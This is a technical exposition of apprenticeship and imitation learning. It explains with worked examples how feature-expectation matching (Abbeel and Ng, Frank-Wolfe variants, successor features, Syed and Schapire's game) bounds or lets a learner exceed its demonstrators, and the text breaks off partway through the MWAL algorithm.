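# Whether imitation learning is limited by its demonstrators' feature expectations

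## Feature expectations and the two convex hulls

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns how to behave by watching someone or something else, the demonstrator, perform a task. Much of the literature calls the demonstrator an "expert", even when it performs badly. Researchers turn to imitation where people can do a task but cannot easily write down a score for it, and driving is the standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a driver trades off: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They admit that, although they drive competently, they could not confidently say how to weigh these against each other.

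Apprenticeship learning, an approach that shaped much of the later work, assumes that the true score for driving is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights. It describes any way of driving by how much of each feature it accumulates. A learner that accumulates the same amounts as the demonstrator earns the same score whatever the weights are, which is a strong guarantee but also means that the learner does no better than the demonstrator. Whether an imitator has to stay at its demonstrators' level depends on what "staying at their level" means, and a little mathematics is enough to distinguish the possible meanings.

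### From a reward to a vector

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It consists of a set of states (such as the positions and speeds of cars on a road), a set of actions (brake, accelerate, change lane), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s) for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

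The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward received t steps after the start by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The value V(π) of a policy π is its expected discounted total reward, with the expectation taken over the random starting state, the random transitions and any randomness in the policy.

In apprenticeship learning the learner does not see the reward. Abbeel and Ng give it a vector φ(s) of k features, numbers between 0 and 1 that anyone can compute from the state, and assume that R(s) = w·φ(s) for some fixed weight vector w that the learner does not know. (Features may depend on the action as well; nothing below changes.) Then:

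V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The first equality is the definition of value, and the next one substitutes the linear reward. The step after that uses linearity of expectation to move the fixed weights outside the expectation. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the vector of the policy's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call this name "somewhat misleading" because the entries are expected discounted totals, not averages per step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the same derivation with a finite number of steps and features of both state and action.

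The vector μ leaves out almost everything about a policy. Two drivers who take different lanes and brake at different moments can still have the same μ, and therefore the same value under every w. This simplification lets us reason about policies geometrically. Each policy is a point in k-dimensional space, each weight vector is a direction, and the value of a policy measures how far its point lies in that direction.

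In a motorway example, driving has two features, speed and clearance (the distance to the car ahead), both on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the discounted totals by 1 − γ, as Abbeel and Ng do when they plot their results, puts the feature expectations on the same scale. Driver A is fast and tailgates. B drives very slowly and leaves a very large gap. D drives slowly and close to the car ahead. C is fairly fast and keeps a decent distance, but the demonstrations come only from A, B and D, in equal shares. The true weights, unknown to the learner, are (0.5, 0.5).

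| Policy | Speed | Clearance | Value with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrator) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B (demonstrator) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| D (demonstrator) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equal mix of A, B and D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C (not demonstrated) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average demonstration scores 0.4 and the best demonstrator scores 0.5, so a claim that the learner cannot beat "the demonstrator" could mean that it cannot score above 0.4 or that it cannot score above 0.5.

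### Mixed policies

The equal mix in the table is itself a policy. A mixed policy draws one policy from a list at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Abbeel and Ng stress that it does not draw again at each step. If it draws π₁ with probability λ and π₂ with probability 1 − λ, its feature expectations are the weighted average λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂).

Choosing between two policies once per episode can give different feature expectations from mixing their action probabilities at each step. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle by moving left twice or right twice, and a single feature equals 1 if it gets past. A driver who always goes left scores 1, as does one who always goes right. A mixed policy that picks one of the two for the whole episode also scores 1. But a policy that flips a fair coin at each of the two steps hits the obstacle half the time and scores 0.5. The general reason,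 given in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023), is that value is typically not linear in a policy's action probabilities. It is linear in the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each state-action pair.

Mixing step by step can also help. If the only way past were to move left once and then right once, both drivers would score 0 and the coin-flipper would score 0.25. An imitator that averages its demonstrators' actions in each state is therefore not a mixture in the sense used here, and arguments about mixtures do not apply to it.

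One can still run a mixed policy as a single policy that randomizes at every step, as long as the probabilities are right. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, restate a method for choosing them from earlier work by Syed, Bowling and Schapire. In each state, the method weights each component policy's action by the probability of drawing that component times how often the component visits that state. At the obstacle, the resulting policy makes its first move left or right with equal probability. After a first move to the left, it always goes left, because the driver who always goes right never reaches that state.

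The conversion also works in the other direction. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves that, in episodes of fixed length, any policy that chooses actions based on the current state and step has the same occupancy measure as some mixture of deterministic policies. If only the features matter, the mixture doesn't need many policies. Abbeel and Ng invoke Carathéodory's theorem, by which any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the result to a broad class of models in which every run eventually ends. In these models, a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy on d performance measures, so three are enough to match speed and clearance.

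### Two hulls, and why the best point is a corner

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Arguments about the limits of imitation involve two convex hulls that are easy to confuse.

The achievable set is the convex hull of the feature expectations of all policies possible in the environment. Zahavy and colleagues call it the feature expectations polytope and build it from the deterministic policies alone. This gives the same set because the feature expectations of randomized policies are weighted averages of those of deterministic ones. Each deterministic policy is a potential corner, and there are usually far too many to list. With |A| actions and |S| states, there are |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies, so a 128 by 128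 grid with four actions per cell has 4 to the power 16,384.

The demonstrators' hull contains only the averages of the demonstrators' points. It lies inside the achievable set and is usually much smaller. If there are no more demonstrators than features, it has no volume. If the four drivers on the motorway are the corners of the achievable set, that set is a quadrilateral and the demonstrators' hull is the triangle between A, B and D. Speed plus clearance is at most 1 everywhere in the triangle, and C lies outside it because its total is 1.4.

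For fixed weights w, the value of a mixture is Σᵢ λᵢ w·μ(πᵢ), a weighted average of its components' values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A linear value is therefore always greatest at a corner of the hull, and if several corners tie for the maximum, it is equally great along the edge or face between them. For the achievable set, this is why mixed policies have no advantage in value over the best ordinary policy, as Syed and Schapire note. For the demonstrators' hull, no mixture of demonstrators beats the best of them, for any w. The highest score in the triangle is 0.5, at A, at B and everywhere on the line between them.

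The claim about mixtures holds for any reward, linear or not, because the value of a mixed policy is always the average of its components' values. Assuming a linear reward extends the limit to every policy whose feature expectations fall inside the demonstrators' hull, including policies that behave like none of the demonstrators. For example, a mixture of 40% C and 60% D never drives like A or B, but its feature expectations are (0.4, 0.4) and it scores 0.4, the same as the recorded average.

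Any point outside the demonstrators' hull beats every demonstrator under some weight vector (by the separating hyperplane theorem), but the true weights may be different. With non-negative weights that sum to one, C is the best driver as long as neither feature has more than three quarters of the weight. If speed has more than that, A is better, and if clearance does, B is. Under a linear reward, then, a learner has to leave the demonstrators' hull to beat the best demonstrator, but leaving it doesn't guarantee that the learner will. Beating the average demonstration is much easier, because copying A alone would do it.

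### What "bounded by the demonstrator" can mean

Someone who calls a learner bounded by its demonstrator may be making any of these claims:

- The method comes with no guarantee of doing better than the demonstrator.
- The method cannot do better, because of what it optimizes.
- No method could guarantee anything better from the same information.

The mildest of these is a missing guarantee. Abbeel and Ng's main theorem guarantees that, with enough demonstrations, the learner's value is at least the demonstrator's minus a small ε. This is only a lower bound, so the theorem allows the learner to do better. One variant of their algorithm gives the designer a list of policies, at least one of which meets the bound, and another policy on the list could be C.

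Training imposes a true ceiling when it forces the learner's feature expectations to within ε of the demonstrator's. If the length of w is at most 1, the learner's value can then be at most ε above or below the demonstrator's. Syed and Schapire objected to this, writing that the apprentice's performance is "both upper- and lower-bounded" by the expert's. In the motorway example, the target is (0.4, 0.4) and a perfect match scores 0.4, which is less than two of the three demonstrators score. The score stays at 0.4 even if the learner knows how to drive like C. The objective sets this ceiling at the level of the average demonstration, so a different objective could remove it without any change in the data.

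The claim about all possible methods needs an argument about information, which a short calculation by Zahavy and colleagues provides. Suppose the weights can be any vector of length at most 1, and we want the policy with the best worst-case score relative to the demonstrator. If a policy's feature expectations differ from the demonstrator's by a vector d, the worst weights point in the opposite direction to d, and the policy loses by the length of d. The best guarantee is therefore minus the smallest distance that any policy can reach. This is at most zero, which a policy achieves by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly.

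C differs from the average demonstration by (0.3, 0.3), a vector of length 0.42, which is an improvement under ordinary weights. But suppose the cars belong to a funeral procession, which should go slowly and stay close together, so that the weights are (−0.5, −0.5). Then the average demonstration scores −0.4, C scores −0.7, and D, the worst driver in the table under ordinary weights, scores best. A learner given only the feature totals cannot tell the procession from normal traffic. Using the average case over possible weights instead of the worst case would not help either if w and −w are equally likely, since every gain under one is an equal loss under the other.

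The learner can be sure that a better policy exists. Zahavy and colleagues observe that a demonstrator who is optimal for some reward must lie on the boundary of the achievable set. The point (0.4, 0.4) lies in the interior, so for every nonzero weight vector some achievable policy beats it. Which policy that is depends on the weights, so the learner cannot guarantee an improvement without knowing something about them, although C may in fact be far better. Knowing only that speed and clearance are both good would rule out the funeral procession, and Syed and Schapire use this kind of knowledge to guarantee more than the demonstrator's value.

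Published statements of the limit are not always clear about which claim they make. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that by design the agent is "not in general intended to outperform the expert". This describes the field's purpose, and they name exceptions. Their research paper of the same year, *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, places a performance "ceiling" where a learner has neither the true reward nor any other correcting signal. This comes closest to the claim about information, although they offer it as an observation, not a theorem. Their own learner gets past the ceiling by receiving the environment's reward as well as the demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) says more bluntly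 that imitation learning (IL) "cannot surpass demonstrator performance". This is too strong as a claim about all imitation learning, because Syed and Schapire had already described an apprentice that can do substantially better than its expert without ever seeing the reward.

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and Bossens, 2025) also reports results above the expert's, on Atari video games and on MuJoCo tasks, in which the learner controls simulated bodies. Its algorithm gives the learner one bonus for trying states and actions it is uncertain about, and another, based on curiosity, for exploring states that deviate from the demonstrated trajectories. The paper calls this imitation learning, but the second bonus rewards departing from the demonstrations. Whether that helps depends on how well novelty correlates with the true score in those games and tasks.

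## Matching the demonstrator: Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng designed their learner to match its demonstrator only in feature expectations, which must end up within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, written μE. A curiosity bonus, by contrast, pushes a learner away from its demonstrations.

The learner starts with the features, an estimate of μE from recorded trajectories, and a procedure that computes the best policy for any given reward. In practice, that procedure needs a model or simulator of the environment. The trajectories only need to include the states the demonstrator visited, because the features depend only on states.

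### From a small distance to a small difference in value

Suppose the learner has found a policy π with ‖μ(π) − μE‖₂ ≤ ε, where the double bars with a 2 stand for the ordinary length of a vector. Then:

|V(π) − V(demonstrator)| = |w·μ(π) − w·μE| = |w·(μ(π) − μE)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μE‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first equality uses the linear reward assumption. The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The last step uses the fact that w has length at most 1. This follows from Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which also keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The derivation uses nothing else about w, so the bound holds for every weight vector that satisfies this assumption, and the learner doesn't need to find the true one.

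Because of the absolute value, the bound works in both directions. Abbeel and Ng state only the lower half in their theorem, although their proof bounds the absolute difference. The upper half is the ceiling to which Syed and Schapire objected. (If the reward is not exactly linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.)

### Searching for weights that favour the demonstrator

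What remains is to find such a policy. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm builds it up from a growing list:

1. Pick any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats the best policy on the list by the largest margin t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best possible policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the list with its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

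In symbols, step 2 computes t = max over w of min over j of w·(μE − μ(πⱼ)). Abbeel and Ng call it an inverse reinforcement learning step because it finds a candidate reward that would explain why the demonstrator behaved as it did and not like any of the policies tried so far. Step 4 then finds an optimal policy for that reward, which usually removes the demonstrator's advantage under it and forces the next candidate to be different.

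Step 2 works like a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points. μE is the positive example, the learner's points are the negative examples, and w is perpendicular to the plane that separates them with the widest gap on either side. An off-the-shelf quadratic programming solver can find w. The margin t equals the distance from μE to the nearest point in the convex hull of the learner's points.

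When the algorithm stops, for every w of length at most 1, at least one policy on its list scores no more than ε below the demonstrator. This policy may differ from one w to another. To get a single policy that is close to the demonstrator for every w, the algorithm finds the weighted average of the listed policies' feature expectations that is nearest to μE, then uses the averaging weights as the probabilities of a mixed policy.

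The hull in this construction is formed from the learner's own policies. It starts as a single point and grows with each new policy, always inside the achievable set. The algorithm does not use the demonstrators' hull. It uses the demonstrations only through μE, so a hundred recordings of one mediocre driver and a hundred of several very different drivers are the same input if their averages agree. The learner can reach points far outside the demonstrators' hull along the way, but it finally mixes its policies to match the demonstrators' average.

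### Two runs on the motorway

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which needs no quadratic program during the search. It keeps one current point μ̄, which starts at μ(π₀). At each iteration it sets w = μE − μ̄, computes the best policy π under those weights, and moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ(π) until it is as close to μE as that line allows. The fraction of the way it moves is

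α = (μ(π) − μ̄)·(μE − μ̄) / ‖μ(π) − μ̄‖₂²

and the new current point belongs to a mixed policy that follows π with probability α and the old mixture otherwise.

The algorithm can be run by hand on the motorway example. The target is the average demonstration, (0.4, 0.4), and the best policy under any weights is one of the four drivers: A (0.9, 0.1), B (0.1, 0.9), C (0.7, 0.7) or D (0.2, 0.2).

| Starting policy | Current point | Weights w | Best policy under w | Fraction α | New point | Mixture |
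|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | C | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 40% C, 60% D |
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.3) | B | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | half A, half B |
| A, continued | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.1, −0.1) | D | 1/3 | (0.4, 0.4) | a third each of A, B and D |

Starting from D, the method finds C immediately and matches the target exactly by following C 40% of the time. Starting from A, it takes two iterations and ends with an equal mix of the three demonstrators, although its input does not identify them. Both mixtures score 0.4 under the true weights (0.5, 0.5).

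The last row shows the ceiling. An equal mix of A and B beats the average demonstration on both speed and clearance and scores 0.5, but it doesn't match the demonstrations. Both entries of μE − μ̄ are now negative, so the method searches for the best policy under a reward that penalizes both features. It finds D, the worst driver, and mixes in just enough of D to lower the score to 0.4. The optimization is working correctly, because the demonstrations don't rule out that the drivers meant to go slowly and stay close together, as in the funeral procession.

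### The mixture and the best policy on the list

The ceiling applies only to the final mixture, not to the individual policies in it. In the run from D, the list contains C, which scores 0.7 on its own. In the run from A, the list contains A and B, which score 0.5, but not C.

A mixture never scores higher than its best component, so at least one policy on the list always meets the lower bound. Syed and Schapire point this out for anyone who would rather not randomize. As the two runs show, how much better the best component is than the demonstrator depends on which policies the search found, and no theorem guarantees that the list will include a driver like C.

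Someone also has to identify the best policy, and the learner cannot do this without knowing w. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer examine the policies and pick one with acceptable performance. A designer who watches C and D on the road and chooses C supplies the information missing from the features, so the improvement over the demonstrations comes from the designer's judgement.

If the demonstrator is optimal, no component of the mixture can score higher than the demonstrator, so a mixture that matches the demonstrator exactly must consist entirely of policies that are just as good. The best component can therefore outperform such a mixture only if the demonstrator is suboptimal.

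In Gammelli and colleagues' version of the algorithm, the learner returns the "best feature matching policy", the single listed policy whose feature expectations are nearest to μE, rather than the mixture or a list for inspection. On the motorway this is D after either run, at a distance of 0.28 from μE, compared with 0.42 for C and 0.58 for A and B. D scores 0.2, half the demonstrations' average. The stopping test ensures only that some mixture is close to μE, so the two-sided bound need not hold for a single policy. Returning a single policy does no harm if μE is a corner of the achievable set, because then only policies at that corner can match it exactly. The textbook introduces the demonstrator as an optimal policy, which makes that case more plausible, but real demonstrators may not be optimal.

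The same textbook warns that with a suboptimal demonstrator the max-margin step can return w = 0 with a margin of zero. This happens on the motorway as soon as the list contains C and D, since no weights then favour the average demonstration over both. If the aim is only to match the demonstrator, a margin of zero means the search is finished. But zero weights reveal nothing about what the demonstrator was after, so for that purpose Gammelli and colleagues recommend maximum margin planning, a later method that tolerates some violations of the margin and so still returns informative weights. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

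### How many iterations and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 bounds the length of the search. Both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations, where k is the number of features. The proof rests on one geometric fact. The new policy is the best one possible in the direction of μE, so its point lies at least as far in that direction as μE itself does. Moving towards it must therefore bring the current point closer to the target. As long as the remaining distance is at least ε, each iteration multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²). The starting distance is at most √k/(1 − γ), and counting how many such reductions bring it below ε gives the theorem.

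Theorem 2 covers the demonstrations. The learner does not know μE and has to estimate it by averaging m recorded trajectories. To ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the learner's value is at least the demonstrator's minus ε, it is enough to have

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

With ten features (k = 10) and γ = 0.9, discounted totals range from 0 to 10, so an error of ε = 1 is a tenth of the scale. For that error and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 20/0.01 · log(400) = 2,000 · 5.99, or about 12,000 trajectories. Cutting the error to a hundredth of the scale would take about 1.2 million. The inequalities in the proof of Theorem 1 allow up to about 6,900 iterations for the same k and γ with ε = 1.

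These counts suffice in the worst case, and they can be far larger than a learner needs. The factor k at the front of the second formula arises because the proof requires the estimate of μE to be within ε/2 in Euclidean distance, which with k features means estimating each one to within ε/(2√k). Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples strays from its expectation, requires a number of samples proportional to one over the square of that accuracy, so √k becomes k.

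Syed and Schapire prove that, for their own algorithm, a sufficient number of trajectories depends on k only through its logarithm. Citing a personal communication from Abbeel, they believe the same reasoning applies to the projection method. The logarithm makes little difference with ten features because their formula has a larger constant. It gives about 10,800 trajectories if its other error terms are zero. With 64 features, their formula gives about 14,000 trajectories and Abbeel and Ng's gives about 100,000.

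### A gridworld with an optimal demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng's first experiments use a 128 by 128 grid on which an agent tries to move north, south, east or west. Each action has a 30% chance of failing, in which case the agent moves at random. They divide the grid into 64 "macrocells" of 16 by 16 cells and give each one a feature that equals 1 while the agent is inside it. Each macrocell has a 10% chance of having a positive reward of random size, and otherwise its reward is zero. The true reward is therefore exactly linear in the features. The demonstrator follows the optimal policy for that reward. Starting positions are uniformly random, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

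In one test, where the learner knew μE exactly, the max-margin and projection versions approached it at similar rates over 40 runs, with the projection version slightly faster. The comparison covers 30 iterations, a tiny fraction of the number the worst-case theorem allows.

Another test compares the algorithm with three simpler imitators as the number of recorded trajectories varies from one to 100,000, averaging results over 20 randomly generated rewards. The "mimic the expert" imitator repeats the demonstrator's action in any cell where it has seen one and acts at random elsewhere. The other two apply a single rule throughout each macrocell. One draws actions at the frequencies the demonstrator showed there, and the other always takes the demonstrator's most common action there.

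The apprenticeship learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the others needed. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions had a non-zero reward. The imitators with one rule per region did better than the mimic at first because they generalize from cell to cell, but they never reached the demonstrator's level. More data would not have helped them, because a single rule for a region's 256 cells cannot express the optimal policy.

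A learner that copies actions needs to have seen nearly all of the grid's 16,384 cells, because a random slip can carry the agent into any of them. More generally, even a copier that is almost right everywhere can drift. For rewards averaged over an unlimited run, *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) notes that a small error in the estimated action probabilities of each state can cause a much larger error in how often the policy visits the states. The error can grow by a factor as large as the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops affecting where the agent is. A learner that matches feature expectations avoids this because it estimates the long-run totals directly and then plans its own way to achieve them.

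The scores in this comparison are for the best policy on the learner's list, not for the mixture. Picking that policy requires the true reward, which the experimenters had and the learner did not. This could in principle slightly overstate the algorithm's performance, but the comparison could not show a learner beating its demonstrator, because the demonstrator was optimal and so the ratio of the two scores cannot exceed 1. The experiment is good evidence that matching needs few demonstrations when the features are right, but it doesn't test whether the best listed policy outperforms a flawed demonstrator.

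### Five styles of driving

The driving experiment used flawed demonstrators on purpose. Abbeel and Ng built a simulator of a three-lane highway on which the learner's car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. Three of its five actions steer to one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road on the left or the right, which is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Fifteen features record the car's lateral position (five of them) and its distance from the nearest car in its lane (ten). One of the two authors then drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

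- Nice: avoid collisions above all, and prefer lanes further to the right.
- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right lane nice: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting anyone.
- Right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- Middle lane: stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars, crashing into any that are there.

For each style the algorithm ran for 30 iterations on a single trajectory of 1,200 samples, and Abbeel and Ng chose one policy from the resulting list by inspection. They report that the chosen policy reproduced the style in every case. There was no true reward to score against, so the evidence consists of videos and a comparison of feature expectations, of which the following are two:

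| Style | Collisions, demonstrated | Collisions, learned | Right lane, demonstrated | Right lane, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.5983 | 0.6041 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.4700 | 0.5759 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7058 | 0.7447 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.2908 | 0.2666 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The nasty learner's collision score was 14% higher than its demonstrator's. That style aimed to hit as many cars as possible, so the learner apparently outdid the demonstrator at its own task. The "right lane nice" learner also spent more time in the right lane than its demonstrator, and still had no collisions. Both results are compatible with the two-sided bound, because each chosen policy is a single policy from the list and need not match the demonstrator closely. The nasty policy, for example, spends about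 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 47%.

These gains are weak evidence of improvement. Two minutes of driving in random traffic give only a rough estimate of how often the teacher crashes, and two of the learners that were supposed to hit cars hit slightly fewer than their teachers did. The weights that produced the policies are easier to interpret. The collision weight is negative in the nice style (−0.08) and strongly positive in the nasty one (0.23), although the theory gives no guarantees about the weights.

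### Projection onto the achievable set

Fifteen years later, Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection method is an instance of a much older procedure. In their Frank-Wolfe paper they restate the learner's task as finding the point x in the achievable set that minimizes

h(x) = ½‖x − μE‖²

This is the projection of the demonstrator's point onto the achievable set. Computing it directly is impractical because the set can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies. The Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956 by Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe, minimizes a convex function over a convex set without computing a projection. At each step, it finds the corner furthest in the downhill direction and moves part of the way there.

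The downhill direction of h at the current point μ̄ is μE − μ̄, which is the weight vector that Abbeel and Ng use. The corner furthest in that direction belongs to the best policy under those weights, so solving the decision process once replaces a search through the corners. Optimization researchers call the move to the nearest point on the line a line search. Zahavy and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the "projection" method is projection-free.

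When the algorithm is viewed as Frank-Wolfe, the standard analysis of that method removes the logarithm from Theorem 1, leaving a number of iterations proportional to k/((1 − γ)²ε²). With ten features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that means about 4,000 iterations instead of 6,900.

A larger gain comes from a variant with "away steps". The ordinary method can only add policies to the mixture, so an early policy that the final mixture doesn't need loses probability slowly, as later additions dilute it. An away step directly reduces such a policy's probability when doing so lowers the error faster than adding a new policy. The error h then falls by at least a constant factor per iteration, so the number of iterations grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². Zahavy and colleagues describe this as the first such rate for apprenticeship learning.

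The constant factor depends on the shape of the achievable set. The guaranteed reduction per iteration is exp(−ρ), with ρ = (1 − γ)²C²/(8k), where C is the facial distance, the smallest gap between a face of the set and the hull of the corners not on that face. On the motorway, this distance is 0.28, the gap between driver C and the line from A to B. Nobody knows the facial distance in a large decision process, and a very small one would make the guarantee worthless. Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound it from the properties of the process.

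They tested both variants on a 5 by 5 grid and on a three-lane driving simulator, with ten runs each, and measured the distance to the demonstrator's feature expectations. The variant with away steps did clearly better in both. Its advantage grew when they spent more computation on solving for each policy and estimating its features, which brings the experiment closer to the theory's assumptions.

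The analysis implies that the original method is slow mainly for good demonstrators. Ordinary Frank-Wolfe already converges at the faster rate when the target lies in the interior of the achievable set, as the average demonstration on the motorway does. That result does not apply to an optimal demonstrator, whose feature expectations lie on the boundary. An estimated target can even fall outside the set, because an average over a few recordings need not be the feature expectations of any policy. The fraction α can then exceed 1, and the learner has to reduce it to 1 to keep a valid mixture. When the target is outside the set, the learner ends at the achievable point nearest to the estimate.

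A faster optimizer doesn't change what the learner converges to. In the motorway example, it still reaches a policy that scores 0.4, only sooner. The learner also needs as many demonstrations as before, since more iterations cannot correct a poor estimate of μE. Zahavy and colleagues use Abbeel and Ng's argument to derive a sampling requirement of the same form, 2k·log(2k/δ) divided by the square of the permitted error.

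### Feature matching with learned features

Some current work with neural networks still uses the old update. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same problem as step 2 of the max-margin algorithm, which is to find the weights of limited length that make the demonstrator look best compared with the learner. For a single learner, a formula gives these weights, which point from the learner's feature expectations to the demonstrator's, as in the projection method.

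At every iteration, Abbeel and Ng solve from scratch for the best policy under those weights, and they keep all the resulting policies for the mixture. Jain and colleagues instead keep one randomized policy, adjust it slightly in the direction that raises its score under the current weights, and then recompute the weights. To reduce the computation, they train a network to predict successor features, the discounted feature totals that the policy will accumulate from a given state and action onwards. They use the same predictions to compute the policy's feature expectations and its value under any weights, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate model of the reward.

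Jain and colleagues also drop the requirement that someone supply the features by hand. Their algorithm learns them from the agent's own experience during training. The bound on the difference in value still requires a reward that is linear in the features, which they say nobody can generally ensure without privileged information. They expect features that distinguish many different behaviours to be rich enough to meet this condition, and they offer their experiments as support.

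Those experiments cover ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which the learner controls simulated bodies, with a single demonstration per task and no record of the demonstrator's actions. The new method's average normalized return was 16% higher than that of the other imitation methods, which included behaviour cloning (direct copying of actions) and several methods that train a separate model to tell the learner from the demonstrator. The objective is still to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, and if the learner matches them exactly, the two-sided bound implies that it gets the same score as the demonstrator under every reward that is linear in the learned features.

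## Using known feature signs: Syed and Schapire's game

A designer who doesn't know the weights often still knows that, other things being equal, more speed and more clearance are better. Syed and Schapire use this knowledge to remove the ceiling that matching imposes. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has no way to use such knowledge, which is why it mixed in the worst driver on the motorway.

Syed and Schapire therefore assume that the designer has given every feature the right sign. For example, a feature that counts crashes gets a minus sign. The features can then take values from −1 to 1, and the unknown true weights are non-negative and sum to one.

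### The best worst case

The learner looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights:

v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μE]

For any given policy, the least favourable weights put everything on the feature where the policy gains least, because a weighted average is never below its smallest entry. The learner is therefore maximizing its smallest advantage on any single feature. On the motorway, where the average demonstration is (0.4, 0.4), the advantages are:

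| Policy | Advantage in speed | Advantage in clearance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Half A, half B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No other mixture of the four drivers does better than C, so the learner picks C and v* = 0.3. C beats the average demonstration by 0.3 for any non-negative weights that sum to one. It can still do worse than the best demonstrator, since A beats C when speed has more than three quarters of the weight.

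*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) shows that this objective differs from feature matching only in its set of possible rewards. Under both, the learner minimizes its largest possible shortfall relative to the demonstrator over that set. Feature matching allows every weight vector of length at most 1, so the learner can do no better than match the demonstrator's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire allow only non-negative weights that sum to one, so the largest shortfall can be negative, in which case the learner outperforms the demonstrator under every reward in the set.

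Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a two-player zero-sum game. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses weights to make that policy perform as badly as possible relative to the demonstrator. The payoff matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy, and v* is the value of the game.

This value is never negative. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gives a short argument that the learner can always use the demonstrator's own policy, which has an advantage of zero on every feature. The original proof is longer because it lets the learner mix only deterministic policies, while the demonstrator may randomize. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the weights are chosen before the policy. Some deterministic policy is always optimal for given weights, so a learner that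 knows the weights can choose one and do at least as well as the demonstrator.

v* is positive only if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature at once. If the recordings came only from D, C would do so by 0.5. If they came only from A, no policy could, because none drives faster than A. The learner would then have to copy A, even though C scores higher under the true weights. Knowing the signs raises the guarantee only when the demonstrator can be beaten on every feature at once.

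### Multiplicative weights

A linear program can solve a small game directly, but this one has as many columns as there are deterministic policies. Syed and Schapire instead adapt a method by Freund and Schapire that never needs the whole table. They call the result MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning). It runs for a number of rounds T chosen in advance:

1. Give each of the k features a weight of 1.
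2. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and call the result w.
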